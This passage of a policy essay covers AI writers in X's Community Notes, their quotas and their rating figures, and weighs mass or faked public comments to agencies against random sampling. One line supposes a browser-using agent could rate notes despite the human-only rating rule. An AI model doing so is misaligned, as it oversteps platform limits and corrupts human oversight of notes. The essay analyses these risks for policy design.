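In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting AI write notes while only humans rate them. X admitted the first AI writer on September 2, 2025. By June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by that writer's developers.

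An AI writer has to pass automatic quality checks before its notes reach raters. X then sets the writer's daily quota based on its success rate, which is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A writer with a 10% rate may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% rate may submit 500. The quotas address the same kind of overload that threatens comment dockets, but an agency could not easily limit how often people comment based on their past success.

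If only humans may rate notes, a thousand AI writers have no votes. But this rule is hard to enforce. X requires a phone number and offers no public interface for automated rating, yet an agent that can use a browser might still rate notes.

Human raters may also approve notes that are persuasive but wrong, as Li and colleagues warned. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a field test in which 13.07% of the AI writer's notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18.02% of human notes, and 1.12% ended up as "not helpful", compared with 4.13% of human notes. The comparison is uncertain because the AI's notes arrived later and so collected fewer ratings. The figures also measure raters' approval rather than the notes' accuracy. Because a single system now writes half of the notes that X shows, its mistakes could spread widely.

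### What a large total can reveal

The best objection to all these procedures is that numbers carry information. Ten thousand angry letters may show that a rule affects many people, or that those it affects care a great deal. Mendelson, in The Regulatory Review, argues that such views are relevant because many rules depend on value judgments, such as how much a nearby accessible toilet matters to wheelchair users. A surge of comments can also alert an agency to resistance or a misunderstanding that it had missed.

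One of Mendelson's own examples suggests a reply. When many people asked the Department of Transportation to let them switch off their airbags, mostly because of unfounded fears, it convened focus groups instead of counting the letters as votes. It concluded that a public information campaign would work better than widespread deactivation. An agency can treat a large number of comments as a reason to investigate, then survey a random sample to measure how many people share the view and how strongly they hold it. An operator who faked a surge of comments could make the agency pay for a survey but could not choose who answered it. Quadratic voting also measures how strongly people hold a view, but only if nobody has two accounts.

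This reply is weaker for small groups. If a rule seriously harms one person in 5,000, a random sample of 1,000 will probably include none of them. The agency would have to learn about the harm from the comments, where one detailed account might be enough if someone reads it.
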